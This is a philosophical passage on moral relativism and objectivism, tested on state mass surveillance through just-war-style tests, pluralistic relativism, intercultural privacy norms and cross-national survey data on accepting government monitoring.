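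A relativist can accept another explanation of why the objecting ally may refuse to draw lots. Judging that an act is right includes judging that it takes proper account of everyone's interests. Someone who opposes blackmail has therefore already counted the other side's wishes and need not count them again. A mere preference for tennis takes no account of the other person, so fairness requires a further step.

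Enoch's argument counts somewhat against theories like Prinz's, which make wrongness depend on the feelings of the person judging. It is weaker against Harman's theory, in which a person's attitudes affect the moral demands on them only through a shared agreement. Enoch describes it as an argument against theories that make moral truth depend on our responses, not as a direct argument for moral truth.

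### Tests for permissible surveillance

Someone who thinks that moral standards bind every state should be able to say what those standards are. Ethicists of surveillance have proposed several general tests, partly by adapting the ethics of war. These mainly concern just cause, legitimate authority, necessity, proportionality, and discrimination between targets and bystanders, and human-rights law uses some of them too. Relativists can also adopt the tests as part of their own moral framework, so the tests are not evidence for objectivism. But an objectivist can use them to assess a case like the call records without claiming that privacy has no exceptions.

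**Just cause.** Kevin Macnish, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the subject, thinks the purpose of surveillance is probably the most fundamental ethical question about it. He warns that "security" is not a complete answer, since one can still ask whether this degree of security is justified and whether watching political dissidents really serves it. Stopping terrorist attacks is a just cause if anything is, so the call-records programme meets this standard, but it might not always do so. If officials later searched the records for tax evaders, they would need a new cause. In the introduction to *The Ethics of Surveillance in Times of Emergency* (2023), Macnish and Adam Henschke observe that the US government kept special powers it received after the attacks of 11 September 2001 even after the original enemy was gone.

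**Legitimate authority.** A police officer may have the authority to watch someone in a way that a stalker does not. Similarly, an elected government acting under a public law has a better claim to keep call records than an intelligence service acting on its own initiative. But legality may not be enough. Skerker (2015) argues in *Moral Concerns with Cyberespionage* that collecting metadata, meaning records of who contacted whom, creates opportunities for abuse. Whether a state may collect it therefore depends partly on how trustworthy and competent its government is. On this view, one state could be entitled to run a programme while another with identical laws was not.

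Skerker judges whether a tactic is necessary by comparing it with the alternatives. One first lists the available tactics for keeping people reasonably free from violations of their rights, then keeps those that are most reliable, effective, proportional and efficient, and finally chooses whichever of these respects rights most. One alternative to the programme is to ask telephone companies for a suspect's past calls once the police have identified the suspect, but this fails if the companies have already deleted the records. The defender will therefore reject it at the second stage. The critic may think it reliable enough to reach the third, where it would be chosen because it respects rights more. Facts can settle how often the companies still have the records the police need, but the result also depends on how much reliability one may give up for the sake of privacy, which facts cannot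 settle.

**Proportionality.** The idea has different meanings in different fields. When a court sentences a criminal, it compares the punishment with a past wrong. In war, one compares the harm of an attack with the future harm that it prevents. A comparison with past wrongdoing cannot justify keeping the records of innocent callers. Frej Klem Thomsen (2019), in *The teleological account of proportional surveillance*, looks to results instead. An act of surveillance φ is proportional if and only if

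good(φ) ≥ bad(φ),

where both sides cover what φ brings about compared with what would have happened otherwise. If ordinary detective work would have stopped an attack anyway, the programme gets no credit for stopping it.

Thomsen's account allows that surveillance may have to meet other moral conditions unrelated to its results, so it does not make Thomsen a consequentialist. But it does require a way of adding up harms. Macnish has listed twelve, including stereotyping, loss of trust, abuse of power and the "chilling effect" that discourages people from speaking or meeting freely. Thomsen finds such lists ad hoc, because nothing shows that they are complete or that each item belongs there. Thomsen prefers to look for what is ultimately good or bad in the act of watching, in the information it yields and in people's responses.

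Suppose, for illustration, that the programme prevents one attack every ten years, that each attack would have killed a hundred people, and that all fifty million of the country's inhabitants have their calls on file. The programme then saves an average of ten lives a year, or one for every five million people. If keeping the records harms no one, the programme is clearly proportional. If it harms each person slightly, its proportionality depends on whether five million tiny harms can outweigh a death, and philosophers disagree about that even when they accept the same numbers.

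According to Macnish and Henschke's summary, the philosopher Tom Sorell thinks that electronic contact tracing in a pandemic may save many more lives than intelligence services save by analysing networks of contacts. Someone could therefore apply the same test to both kinds of mass surveillance and accept one but reject the other.

Some philosophers would make the proportionality test stricter, for example by requiring the good to exceed the bad by a clear margin, or by ruling out very bad surveillance however much good it does. Thomsen argues against such changes and concludes that the necessity test is enough without a proportionality test. This makes sense if doing nothing counts as an alternative, because a programme that does more harm than good is worse than doing nothing and so is not the best available option. Thomsen still thinks proportionality may be useful in practice as a rough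 first filter.

In the ethics of war, the principle of discrimination forbids soldiers to aim at civilians, although most theorists allow some unintended harm to them. This principle is hard to apply to surveillance because the security service collects innocent people's records on purpose, so it can't easily call this a side effect. But a stored record harms a person far less than a bomb does. Macnish suggests that cameras in a public square can be justified, even though they monitor everyone, if they target only people who seem to pose a threat. The programme's defender can make the same argument, since officials look up only a terrorist's contacts and those people's contacts.

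Bellaby notes that an agency often cannot know whether someone is a legitimate target until it has investigated them. His solution is to begin with less harmful methods and move to more harmful ones when the findings justify it. The defender will regard keeping call records as the first and mildest step, to be followed by searches and telephone taps only if there is evidence. The critic will object that even the first step requires some evidence about the person, and that there is none about most people whose records are kept. They disagree about whether storing someone's records already amounts to treating them as a target, and Bellaby's test does not settle that question.

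### How shared standards lead to opposite verdicts

People who agree that there are general standards can still disagree about what they permit. In *Privacy Versus Security* (2007), the philosopher Kenneth Himma argues that privacy must yield when it directly conflicts with the most important security interests. For example, a psychologist may be right to keep a confidence if revealing it would only prevent a minor property crime, but not if revealing it is necessary to prevent a murder. Himma accepts that no one may override a right merely to bring about good consequences. But he thinks a more important right can justify overriding a less important one, and that the right to life is more important than the right to privacy. He also argues that the main theories of state legitimacy, from social contract theories to utilitarianism, all give priority to security.

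Himma's principle supports the defender only if the programme really saves lives and nothing less intrusive would, because otherwise there is no genuine conflict. Himma approves of the general principle behind the USA PATRIOT Act, the American law passed after the 2001 attacks, but rejects many of its provisions because he thinks they fail this test. For example, he doubts that inspecting library records makes anyone safer, because he thinks terrorists are too careful to borrow books on their plans from a public library.

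Bellaby rejects the choice between security and privacy. He defines security as the protection of all of a person's vital interests, which include privacy, liberty and autonomy as well as bodily safety. A state that reads people's letters to protect their lives therefore makes them more secure in one way and less secure in another. Himma could reply that physical safety still matters more than privacy, whatever we call "security", and his murder example supports him. But that example compares one person's secret with one person's life. We can't infer from it how to weigh a slight risk of death against the loss of everyone's privacy, which is closer to what the programme involves.

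George Lucas, a philosopher who writes on military ethics, argues in *NSA Management Directive #424* (2014) that a public policy is morally justifiable only if the public would voluntarily consent to it when fully informed. He takes this to be the core of Edward Snowden's case for leaking documents in 2013 about the US National Security Agency's surveillance. Snowden objected that officials who run such programmes in secret are "governing in the dark", and that their programmes lack legitimacy even if the public might have supported them.

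Suppose the call-records programme works only if it stays secret, because terrorists who knew about it would stop using telephones. Someone who follows Himma could conclude that the state may run it, since lives depend on it, while someone who follows Snowden would conclude that it may not. Lucas's position is harder to apply, because the public might be willing to accept a secret programme if it knew everything, yet not have accepted it. Lucas wonders whether citizens agree to secret police work simply by having laws that allow it, or whether officials must also declare publicly how they interpret those laws. The political theorist Rahul Sagar has examined the related difficulty that citizens cannot easily oversee what a state must hide from them.

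Skerker also appeals to consent, but to the consent of an imaginary person who has no particular nationality and wants their rights not to be violated. The test is whether this person would contradict themselves by rejecting a policy that protects them. This standard is the same everywhere, although its results vary with the threat and the government's trustworthiness. Results under Lucas's standard can also vary with what a fully informed public would accept. If that public would accept the programme in the defender's country but not in the critic's, a single universal principle permits it in the first and forbids it in the second. Part of the disagreement about surveillance may therefore disappear even if objectivism is true.

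### What these disagreements cost objectivism

The conflict between Himma's principle and Snowden's does not refute objectivism, because objectivism does not imply that people will agree. The conflict means only that at least one of the principles is wrong about the secret programme, just as two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis cannot both be right.

The disagreement between Himma and Lucas weakens the objectivist's claim that people can know moral truths. An objectivist could still hold that moral truths exist but that nobody can discover them, though Enoch calls this "a very small comfort". Himma and Lucas have both thought carefully about surveillance, and neither is obviously ignorant or biased. If each learns that the other has considered similar evidence and reached a different principle, each has some reason to be less confident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,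 some philosophers give special weight to disagreements of this kind because trained people who know one another's arguments are the most likely to be free of ordinary errors.

Objectivists may hope that the disagreement is temporary. Derek Parfit argued that people have reasoned about morality independently of religion for only a relatively short time, so it is too early to give up on agreement. The ethics of surveillance is younger still. Himma dates the widespread belief in a distinct right to privacy to an 1890 article by two American lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis. But governments cannot use the hope of eventual agreement to decide what to do about call records now.

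Enoch sees a problem with objectivists relying too often on the claim that easy cases have objective answers and hard ones have none. On that view, blackmailing peaceful dissidents would be wrong everywhere, but there would be no fact about whether a programme that keeps call records for a year is proportional. A critic who says that the programme is definitely wrong would then be mistaken, and so would a defender who says that it is definitely right. The objectivist would have to explain two errors instead of one, and would have nothing to tell either party about the question that divides them.

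## Positions that combine universal limits with cultural variety

Enoch thinks it is a weakness for objectivists to say that only easy moral questions have objective answers. Several philosophers defend a similar view. They think some practices are wrong in every society, but that past a certain point the truth depends on what a society values most. On this view, the critic and the defender of the call-records programme would both have to condemn the blackmail of peaceful dissidents, but each might be right about call records by the standards of their own tradition.

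### David Wong's pluralistic relativism

David Wong, a former student of Harman's, develops this idea in detail as pluralistic relativism. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023), he argues for a "bounded plurality" of true moralities, meaning that more than one morality is true but many are not.

Wong encountered the problem early, growing up Chinese American in the Midwest with a mother who thought that meeting one's responsibilities, above all to family, mattered more than being happy. He partly agreed with her, but he also wanted to be free to pursue happiness. He finds a similar conflict in the film *A Great Wall*, in which a girl in China learns about privacy from her American cousin and then objects when her mother opens her letters. The mother doesn't see why she should need permission to know what is going on in her daughter's life.

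Wong's argument starts from moral ambivalence. According to a review of his 2006 book *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, people become less sure that their own judgment is uniquely right when they recognise that an opponent is reasonable. The critic might feel this after a long talk with the defender, whose ranking of safety above privacy the critic understands but does not share.

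Wong explains how the two rankings could both be true by appealing to the purposes of morality, which he says are to enable people to cooperate without relying on force and to help each person bring some order to conflicting motives. In a conversation with Richard Marshall in *The Pluralist*, he compares moralities to bridges. People build bridges to cross water or a gap, so a good design depends on that purpose and the available materials rather than on the builder's whim. In morality the material is human nature, which includes much self-interest as well as concern for others.

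Wong derives several limits from this. Every adequate morality must include reciprocity, returning good for good, because cooperation often conflicts with self-interest and people need some relief from that strain. It must also meet a condition he calls "justifiability to the governed", which forbids using falsehoods, such as the natural inferiority of an ethnic group or the natural incapacity of women, to justify subordinating people's interests. He argues that morality evolved as a largely voluntary form of cooperation, which people can accept without being coerced or deceived. Because people who share values still disagree about how to apply them, an adequate morality must also value accommodation, a willingness to stay on constructive terms with opponents even when the disagreement cannot be resolved. In the 2006 book he adds that people learn to set priorities and carry out plans only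 through close relationships, especially with those who raise them, so morality must also make room for family ties.

Wong thinks that different moralities can satisfy these limits, just as an arch and a suspension bridge can both carry traffic. What the limits leave open depends on "local criteria", which express a group's own priorities. A rights-centred morality and a relationship-centred one may both satisfy the limits, and Wong believes that no single coherent morality could best express everything human beings value.

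An objectivist may reply that one true morality could also allow for this variety, by requiring different policies in different circumstances or by permitting either policy anywhere. Wong's appeal to local criteria implies that circumstances do not explain all the variation. Two adequate moralities might still rank privacy and safety differently if the critic's country and the defender's faced the same threat. An objectivist who thinks that either policy is permissible must also say that the critic is mistaken in calling the programme wrong, whereas on Wong's view the critic's judgment can be true.

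The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that moral ambivalence is common. Many people admit that their opponents are reasonable without losing any confidence in their own views. Those who do lose confidence may already find pluralistic relativism plausible, in which case their ambivalence is weak evidence for it. An objectivist can also explain ambivalence, because a reasonable person's disagreement about any hard question is some reason to doubt one's own answer. But the reviewer thinks the central argument works without ambivalence, because it needs only the claim that facts about human nature narrow the range of adequate moralities without reducing it to one.

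Wong accepts that ignorance and self-interest cause much moral disagreement. But he finds it "abstract and hand-wavy" to explain all of it this way, because people who do so seldom study the other tradition in any depth. Studying Confucianism convinced him that its best versions are not in error, and he concluded the same about the best versions of some Western ethics. He says he is not at all sure that he has fully understood the matter.

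### Which surveillance regimes the limits exclude

Wong's limits apply to whole moralities, but one can test a surveillance regime against them by asking whether any morality within the limits could approve of it.

Suppose a government records the calls of one ethnic minority because it believes that members of the minority are violent by nature. Because the belief is false, the regime fails the test of justifiability to the governed, even if the majority has held the belief for centuries. A regime could violate reciprocity by taking records from everyone in a remote province and using them only to protect the capital. People in the province would give up some privacy and get no safety in return. Accommodation rules out blackmailing the opposition leader, along with any use of call records to find and ruin peaceful opponents, since a government that does this has stopped trying to live with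 people who disagree with it. A state that paid children to report what their parents say at dinner would damage the relationships that Wong thinks people need to become capable adults, so a relationship-centred morality has even more reason to reject the practice than a rights-centred one.

Secret programmes are harder to judge by Wong's limits. A government that keeps everyone's call records without telling them has offered no justification, so it has not offered a false one. Whether people have voluntarily accepted the programme depends on Lucas's question about consent to secret police work, which Wong's limits do not answer. It is also unclear how much falsehood a justification may contain. A minister may honestly overstate how many attacks a programme has stopped, but Wong's examples concern falsehoods about the nature of whole groups of people, which are much worse than an inflated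 statistic.

In its most defensible form, the call-records programme is probably within the limits. Its government has announced it, gives accurate reasons for it, treats everyone's records alike, protects everyone and leaves peaceful opponents alone. A country that forbids such programmes and accepts a somewhat greater danger of attack is within the limits too. The limits also do little to settle how long a state may keep the records or whether a judge must approve each search, which are the kinds of detail legislators argue about.

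A relationship-centred country may still have to respect privacy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Comparative Philosophy*, Wong points out that whether Chinese tradition recognises individual rights depends on what one means by a right. The Chinese and Western traditions arguably share the idea of a right if it means a justifiable claim on others to let one have or do something, but arguably not if a right must also hold independently of what makes a human life good. The defender can therefore say that people have a right to privacy because families and neighbourhoods go badly without it. Chang (2022), in *Communitarianism, Properly Understood*, similarly denies that communitarian philosophy supports the "Asian values" argument that rights are incompatible with communitarian societies. The critic and the defender might then agree that there is a right to privacy but disagree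 about its basis and how readily it must give way.

### Foot, Copp and Berlin

Philippa Foot came to a similar view from the objectivist side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that the concept of morality and common features of human nature establish some objective truths, for example that the Nazi attempt to exterminate the Jews was wrong. Where these do not settle a question, a judgment may be true by one society's standards and false by another's, but neither true nor false absolutely, as with judgments of beauty. But Foot may not need relative truth to explain such cases. A better understanding of human nature might settle more disputes than she expected, or it might be objectively true that two conflicting practices are both permissible.

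According to David Copp, a moral code is justified for a society if the society would be rationally required to choose it. That choice depends partly on the society's values, which vary, and partly on its basic needs, which Copp thinks all societies share. These include the need to maintain its population and its system of cooperation from one generation to the next. Because needs count for more than values, he expects justified codes to be similar and to promote whatever people need in order to act rationally at all, such as physical survival, self-respect and friendship.

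This leaves less room for variety than Wong's theory, but it doesn't obviously settle the dispute over call records. Preventing attacks serves survival, but someone who knows that the state lists everyone she calls may find some friendships harder to keep up. Each party can appeal to a basic need. To decide between them using Copp's theory, we would have to know how much the programme affects each need and which need matters more.

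Isaiah Berlin thought that some conflicts between values have no such solution. He held that many values are objective but incommensurable, meaning that no common measure exists for comparing them. His examples include liberty and equality, and justice and mercy. If liberty and safety from attack are another such pair, Thomsen's test of proportionality will sometimes give no answer. Berlin rejected the label "relativism", but if reason cannot resolve these conflicts, he has conceded something to relativists.

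Objectivists can reply that one good may be better than another even when nobody can tell which. Some comparisons are also easy: almost anyone would let the police read one letter to prevent a massacre, so liberty and safety are at most impossible to compare when the stakes are closer. The conflict Berlin describes also need not have anything to do with culture, since it could arise among the critic's own compatriots or within the critic's own mind, much as Wong's upbringing left him divided.

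### Whether a living state can be distant enough

Bernard Williams thought that relativism is right about some societies because they are too remote from ours, a view he called the relativism of distance. In what he called a notional confrontation, we know about another outlook, such as that of a medieval samurai, but could not adopt it without losing our grip on reality. Williams thought it inappropriate to call such an outlook just or unjust. In a real confrontation, the other outlook is an option for us, and we may judge it.

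The call-records programme is not distant in this sense. The critic's parliament could pass the same law next year, and France and the United States have both had roughly similar programmes despite their very different legal traditions. A better example would be a state that watches its people in the name of a sacred king who they believe is entitled to know their thoughts. Foreigners may be unable to share that belief, but they could still install the same kind of cameras, because a government can copy a method without adopting the outlook behind it.

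The outlook would also be more remote from some people than from others. Some of the king's subjects may move abroad, and others may stay but come to doubt him. These people have a real choice between outlooks, and they have a use for the words "just" and "unjust". A foreigner who talks with them would find it hard to insist that the words do not apply. Present-day states that trade and exchange people are therefore probably never far enough apart for Williams's relativism to rule out moral judgment of their surveillance. It applies more easily to the spies of an ancient court, but even there one may ask why being unable to adopt an outlook should stop us from thinking it unjust.

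Williams allowed that reason might fail to settle a real confrontation. His view therefore lets the critic condemn the programme without assuring the critic of an argument that the defender would have to accept. Objectivists find this unsatisfying, because if two outlooks have enough in common for the confrontation to be real, that common ground might also provide a way to resolve it.

### Sharing a norm without sharing its interpretation

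Writers on information ethics, the study of moral questions about data and computing, face the same problem in practice. They want to find principles that different cultures can share, without imposing Western ones on everyone else.

Philip Brey (2007), in *Is Information Ethics Culture-Relative?*, concludes from evidence about Japan, China and Thailand that cultures differ deeply over privacy, but he does not think this puts them beyond criticism. Someone who defends internet censorship because it makes society more stable is wrong by their own standard if censorship in fact breeds discontent and resistance. One can also criticise a culture's whole conception of the good by pointing to goods that it overlooks. Critics of individualism, for instance, say it leaves many people greedy, depressed and lonely, while critics of collectivist systems say that strong state control leads to corruption.

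Brey nevertheless thinks there may never be a conclusive argument, because people might listen to every objection with an open mind and still keep their core beliefs. He infers that anyone who wants another culture to adopt a value must first understand that culture's morality thoroughly, then show either that the value would serve its conception of the good or that the conception is flawed. For example, the critic could try to show that people in trouble stop phoning their relatives once they know the state keeps a record, which would matter to a defender who cares about families. If the programme has no such effect, the critic has to challenge the defender's conception of the good, and Brey sees little hope of proving that conception wrong.

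Brey's own position contains a tension. He rejects the argument that a belief is true for a society whenever the society needs it in order to function, because the argument could justify the beliefs of fascist societies, whose practices he calls "clearly unethical". Yet he also says that it is hard to give conclusive arguments for any universal moral principle. He could reasonably answer that people can know fascism is wrong without a conclusive argument, but an objectivist would say the same.

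Charles Ess (2020), in *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism*, tries to show how cultures can share a norm and still apply it differently. "Pros hen" is Greek for "towards one", and the idea comes from Aristotle. We call an apple healthy because it contributes to health, and an appetite healthy because it is a sign of health. The two meanings differ, but both refer to health. In Ess's main example, Germany and the United States protect privacy mainly as a good of the individual, and China and Thailand mainly as a good of the family or group. He interprets both practices as pointing towards one norm of privacy. People need what Aristotle called phronesis to tell whether two practices share a norm. This is a practical judgment that improves with use and lets people correct their earlier misjudgments.

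Ess tested the idea while helping to write ethical guidelines for internet researchers. Norway restricted the recording of people in public places much more tightly than the United States did, but in both countries the rules followed what people there expected. A norm of respecting people's expectations works well enough for researchers, but it is less reassuring when the state does the recording, because a government could satisfy the norm by watching people until they come to expect it.

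A more ambitious application concerns China's social credit system, which rates people's conduct and is regarded by Western critics as a threat to privacy. Ess (2021), in *2021 Summer Issue Special*, reports Rockwell Clancy's suggestion that this system and the Western emphasis on privacy are different solutions to the same problem of making a large society function. But nearly every public institution is meant to help society function, and a Stasi officer could have defended the Stasi on the same grounds. This aim is therefore too general to use for distinguishing a local interpretation of a norm from a violation of it.

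Pak-Hang Wong (2009), in *What Should We Share?*, had already made a similar objection to Ess's theory. Wong argues that unless Ess can say what counts as a legitimate shared point of reference, people may cite almost any fact to justify contradictory interpretations of a norm, and the theory becomes relativist. In response to later objections of this kind, Ess says that people can recognise errors in their practical judgment, and that they can misuse any doctrine. For example, states have abused the principle in just war theory that permits some unintended civilian deaths. This reply does not fully answer the objection, because people can correct an error of judgment only if something makes it an error.

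Ess concedes that one must sometimes take a stand, and he starts his own from human freedom, on which he bases rights to privacy, free expression and disobedience. Someone who values privacy for the sake of the family may not start there. In *Cybernetic Pluralism in an Emerging Global Information and Computing Ethics*, Ess (2007) had already accepted that conflicts arising from such differences are "not always resoluble".

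Cultures could perhaps share a norm with a fixed meaning but justify it in different ways. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom, for example, defends privacy on Buddhist grounds, as a protection against evils such as greed for power, without relying on individual autonomy. Pak-Hang Wong doubts that this approach will work in general, because large traditions contain conflicting ideas. Western utilitarians may accept a rule that other Western philosophers reject, and Confucianism also has several schools, so a single tradition might justify both a norm and its denial. Wong also objects to appeals to practical advantage. If China's surveillance of the internet is wrong only because it damages China's interests, critics can accuse the government of incompetence but not of acting unethically.

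He proposes that cultures should look for shared values, such as human flourishing, but leaves open which values these are. The critic and the defender may already both value privacy and safety but disagree about what those values require. "Flourishing" is at least as open to interpretation as any norm that Ess discusses, so the objection to Ess applies here too until someone defines it.

Himma (2008), in *The intercultural ethics agenda from the point of view of a moral objectivist*, argues that objectivism gives firmer support than cultural relativism to the principle that agreement among cultures on information ethics is good, though he thinks the two do equally well in other respects. A simple relativist can say only that agreement is good by the standards of those who value it. David Wong can say more, since he thinks every adequate morality must value accommodation. But accommodation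 is a way of living with disagreement, so it does not give the critic and the defender a reason to think that either would be nearer the truth if they agreed, as an objectivist may hope.

### Who decides where the universal part ends

Anyone who combines universal limits with local variety has to say where the limits lie. David Wong can answer that the limits depend on facts about human beings, not on anyone's decision. But whether a morality works adequately is not a purely factual question. A population under close surveillance, for example, may cooperate smoothly for decades. Wong can object that its cooperation depends on fear, but only because he has already described the function of morality as cooperation that does not rely on force.

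Someone with a different idea of what morality is for may reject Wong's limits. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of Mahayana Buddhists, who hold that everyone can overcome self-interest completely and so need not accept that morality must make concessions to it. Wong admits that approaches other than his naturalistic one may be legitimate, but then it is unclear what authority his limits have over people who take another approach.

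Even people who accept the limits have to interpret them. The defender thinks citizens who give up their call records get a fair return, because the state makes them safer. The critic thinks a very small gain in safety is not a fair return. If each society may decide for itself what counts as a fair return, the requirement of reciprocity excludes hardly anything. If societies can be wrong about it, there is an objective truth about how much safety is worth how much privacy, and the critic and the defender are disagreeing about that truth after all.

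A similar problem arises within a society. In his 2006 book, Wong says that, within the universal limits, a group's accepted norms determine whether its members' moral statements are true. The reviewer imagines a few Confucian families in the United States who put family before individual freedom. They belong to both groups, and American norms seem to make them mistaken while Confucian norms make them right. In the interview with Marshall, Wong denies that belonging to a group makes anyone subject to its norms, and says that individuals absorb several influences in their own ways. Dissenters are then not wrong by definition, but Wong moves closer to the view that moral truth is relative to each person. If that view is right, the defender cannot answer a dissenting compatriot by citing their country's tradition.

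Surveillance can make it harder to tell which norms a group accepts. The reviewer observes that norms do not become true for a group if its members accept them only under coercion. A state that knows who calls whom can find the people organising against it, and if they fall silent, the state's values will seem more widely accepted than they are. A government that wants a surveillance programme also has an interest in calling it part of the national culture. One remedy would be to count a norm as a group's own only if members have been free to argue against it. But that would be another universal limit, and a community that leaves such matters to its elders could question who had the right to set it.

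## How far cultures differ over privacy and state monitoring

The critic and the defender of the call-records programme are invented, so their disagreement isn't evidence that real societies disagree about whether the individual or the community comes first. Descriptive relativists think that societies do disagree this deeply about morality. Evidence from languages, laws, customs and surveys can support or undermine that claim.

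Brey looks for three kinds of evidence that two cultures share a value. Conceptual evidence shows whether both have a concept with a similar meaning, such as privacy. Institutional evidence shows whether their laws and written rules express similar principles. Behavioural evidence shows whether people act as if they accepted a principle. If a culture has a rule against peeking into other people's purses, for example, most people should avoid doing it, disapprove of those who do, and feel ashamed if caught.

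### Words, laws and customs

Brey applied these tests to Japan, China and Thailand in 2007, relying mostly on scholars who had studied each country. The vocabulary of privacy differed greatly from English. A Japanese word for "private", *watakusi*, also means "partial, secret and selfish", and people consider things that are private in this sense less worthy than public ones. The Chinese word closest to "privacy", *yinsi*, meant a shameful secret and had only recently come to cover any personal information someone wants to keep from others. Thai speakers borrowed the English word "private" in the late nineteenth or early twentieth century and used it for the sphere in which one may dress casually.

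The laws differed too. According to one of Brey's sources, China had no law protecting an individual right to privacy, although legal protection had improved since the 1980s. Thailand introduced privacy legislation and a constitution guaranteeing basic human rights only in 1997. Another source reported that the Thai privacy laws had little effect in practice. Customs looked more familiar, at least in Japan, where conventions restrict access to information, places and objects, and forbid looking under people's clothes in the street.

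Brey tentatively concluded that all three traditional cultures had customs resembling respect for privacy but recognised no individual right to it. He traced the lack of such a right partly to Buddhism, which teaches that the self is an illusion and so gives little support to the idea of an independent person with rights to defend. This conclusion and similar findings about intellectual property and freedom of information convinced him that descriptive relativism is true of information ethics.

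The evidence from vocabulary is weaker than it looks. Brey himself accepts that a culture may hold a value without a word that translates neatly, and people may guard a shameful secret as carefully as any other. The contrast with the West is also partly a matter of timing. If Himma is right that widespread belief in a distinct right to privacy dates only from 1890, most Westerners in history lacked the concept too.

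The legal contrast has since narrowed, but laws are better evidence of what governments want than of what a culture values. China adopted a Personal Information Protection Law in 2021, as Kostka (2023) notes in *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts*. Thailand passed a general data protection act in 2019, and Japan has repeatedly amended its 2003 act. But Brey had already warned that governments might adopt individual rights because they benefit the economy, and so the collective, without regarding them as inalienable. A country can also regulate personal information while its government watches people closely. According to Lee and Zhou in *FRT Regulation in China*, the Chinese government has made facial recognition part of a national surveillance architecture. Conversely, a one-party state may fail to protect a kind of privacy that its people value.

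The psychologist Irwin Altman argued in 1977 that people in every society regulate how accessible they are to others, but that their customs for doing so differ. The legal scholar Russell Miller quotes him in *Privacy and Power* as saying that these customs are "probably unique to the particular physical, psychological, and social circumstances" of a culture. For example, one family may close doors, while another that shares a single room may give its members privacy by not looking and not asking. A visitor who looked only for closed doors would wrongly conclude that the second family didn't value privacy.

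If Altman is right, the critic and the defender both come from societies that value some control over access to oneself. Ess goes further and interprets cultural differences over privacy as versions of a single norm. Valuing such control does not settle how either society should regard the state. Someone may carefully hide a love affair from the neighbours and still think the police are entitled to know about it. The customs Brey describes mostly concern what people may learn about one another, so they are poor evidence of what anyone thinks about state access to call records.

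### Dignity and liberty in the West

Brey compared Asian countries with "the West", but Western countries also differ among themselves. In 2004 the legal scholar James Whitman argued that Europeans understand privacy mainly as an aspect of personal dignity and Americans mainly as an aspect of liberty, especially freedom from intrusion by the state.

Russell Miller sees a similar divide in reactions to Edward Snowden's leaks about the US National Security Agency. The Free University of Berlin's academic senate made Snowden an honorary member, and a landowner in Dresden named a plaza after him, while the US government charged him with crimes. The German press called the story the "NSA-Affäre", which implies a scandal, but American journalists hardly ever gave it the "-gate" suffix they attach to trivial controversies. Miller concludes that "there is no privacy. There are only privacies", though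 he admits one can exaggerate the contrast.

These reactions do not fit Whitman's account well. If Americans think of privacy as freedom from the state, they should have been at least as angry as the Germans. But Germans had learned that a foreign agency was spying on them and their chancellor, whereas Americans could regard the same agency as their protector. To find out whether their values differ, we would need to know how Americans would react if a German agency collected their calls. Surveys do not answer that question, but researchers can at least use them to ask people in different countries about their own governments.

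For *Between security and convenience*, Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021) surveyed 6,633 people in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States about facial recognition. A survey firm recruited them through mobile apps and websites in August and September 2019. The researchers left out the 8% who had never heard of the technology. They also cite the then-latest World Values Survey, which asked whether governments should have the right to keep people under video surveillance in public.

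| Share of respondents who | China | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept facial recognition in general | 67% | 38% | 50% | 48% |
| accept its private use | 71% | 33% | 50% | 52% |
| accept its use by government | 51% | 38% | 42% | 37% |
| accept private companies managing it | 17% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| accept central government managing it | 60% | 37% | 47% | 35% |
| support government surveillance in general | 52% | 40% | 47% | 38% |
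| say government should "definitely" have a right to public video surveillance (World Values Survey) | 43% | 26% | 35% | 23% |

Germans have a reputation for caring about privacy more than anyone else, and they are the least willing to accept facial recognition in general. But they are no more hostile than Americans to its use by government, where the differences between the two countries are too small to mean much. Americans are far more willing than Germans to accept private use or use by private companies. This roughly fits Whitman's contrast, since a camera in a shop can offend against dignity as much as a police camera can, without involving the state.

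For the call-records programme, it matters more that the order of the countries changes with the question. Someone could cite the second row to show that Americans are relaxed about surveillance, or the last row to show the opposite. Respondents may not have settled views on some of these matters. For example, 58% of Germans accepted facial recognition managed by government-business partnerships, but few accepted it from business alone.

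Chinese respondents were the most accepting on nearly every question, which seems to support Brey. However, only about half of them accepted government use, and that figure may be too high. The sample covers internet users, who answered for small rewards and may like technology more than other people do. Kostka and colleagues also could not rule out that some Chinese respondents hid their real opinions for fear of the state. They cite a separate study of 6,100 people in China, in which 83% wanted more control over their data and 75% wanted the option of a traditional form of identification.

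### Culture or political trust

Comparing four countries is not enough to establish why they differ. China differs from Germany in its philosophical traditions, but also in its form of government, recent economic growth and press freedom. Comparing more countries makes it easier to separate these influences.

*Comparing public support for digital surveillance policies in 50 countries* (Jin, Guo and Lu, 2024) uses answers from 75,721 World Values Survey respondents to test cultural, institutional and informational explanations of support for video and internet surveillance. The effect of institutional factors depended on a country's level of political trust, and the effect of informational factors differed between the two types of surveillance. Only cultural factors had a consistent effect across both types of surveillance and all levels of trust.

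This is probably the best evidence that culture matters in its own right, because it covers so many countries and the effect holds whether trust is high or low. But the effect may still be small. The difference also may not be one of basic moral values, since culture may also affect how dangerous people think the world is or how they expect officials to behave.

Another survey suggests how much the form of government matters. For the 2016 round of the International Social Survey Programme, research teams asked people around the world the same questions, including whether governments should have the right to monitor e-mails and other information exchanged online. A later question mentioned measures taken "in the name of national security" and asked about collecting information on anyone in the country without their knowledge. Among 22,443 respondents in 29 countries, 33% were more favourable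 when the question mentioned national security, 20% less favourable, and 47% gave the same answer.

In liberal democracies such as Sweden and Norway, people accepted the measure more when the question mentioned security, but in less liberal countries, including Hungary, India and Turkey, they accepted it less on average. Within countries, neither voting for the governing party nor being on the political right made a clear difference to the effect.

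One possible explanation is that "national security" means different things under different governments. In a democracy the phrase may suggest defence against invasion, while in an autocracy it may suggest the hunt for the regime's opponents. Citizens of both could want protection from foreign enemies and object to persecution at home, yet respond to the phrase in opposite ways. They would then be disagreeing about what their governments are doing, as Wolfers's warning about the ambiguity of "national security" should lead us to expect.

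The comparison does not isolate the effect of mentioning security, though, because one question is also about the internet and the other about collecting information secretly. Everyone also answered the questions in the same order. Turkish respondents may have objected to the secrecy and ignored the justification, so the explanation remains a guess.

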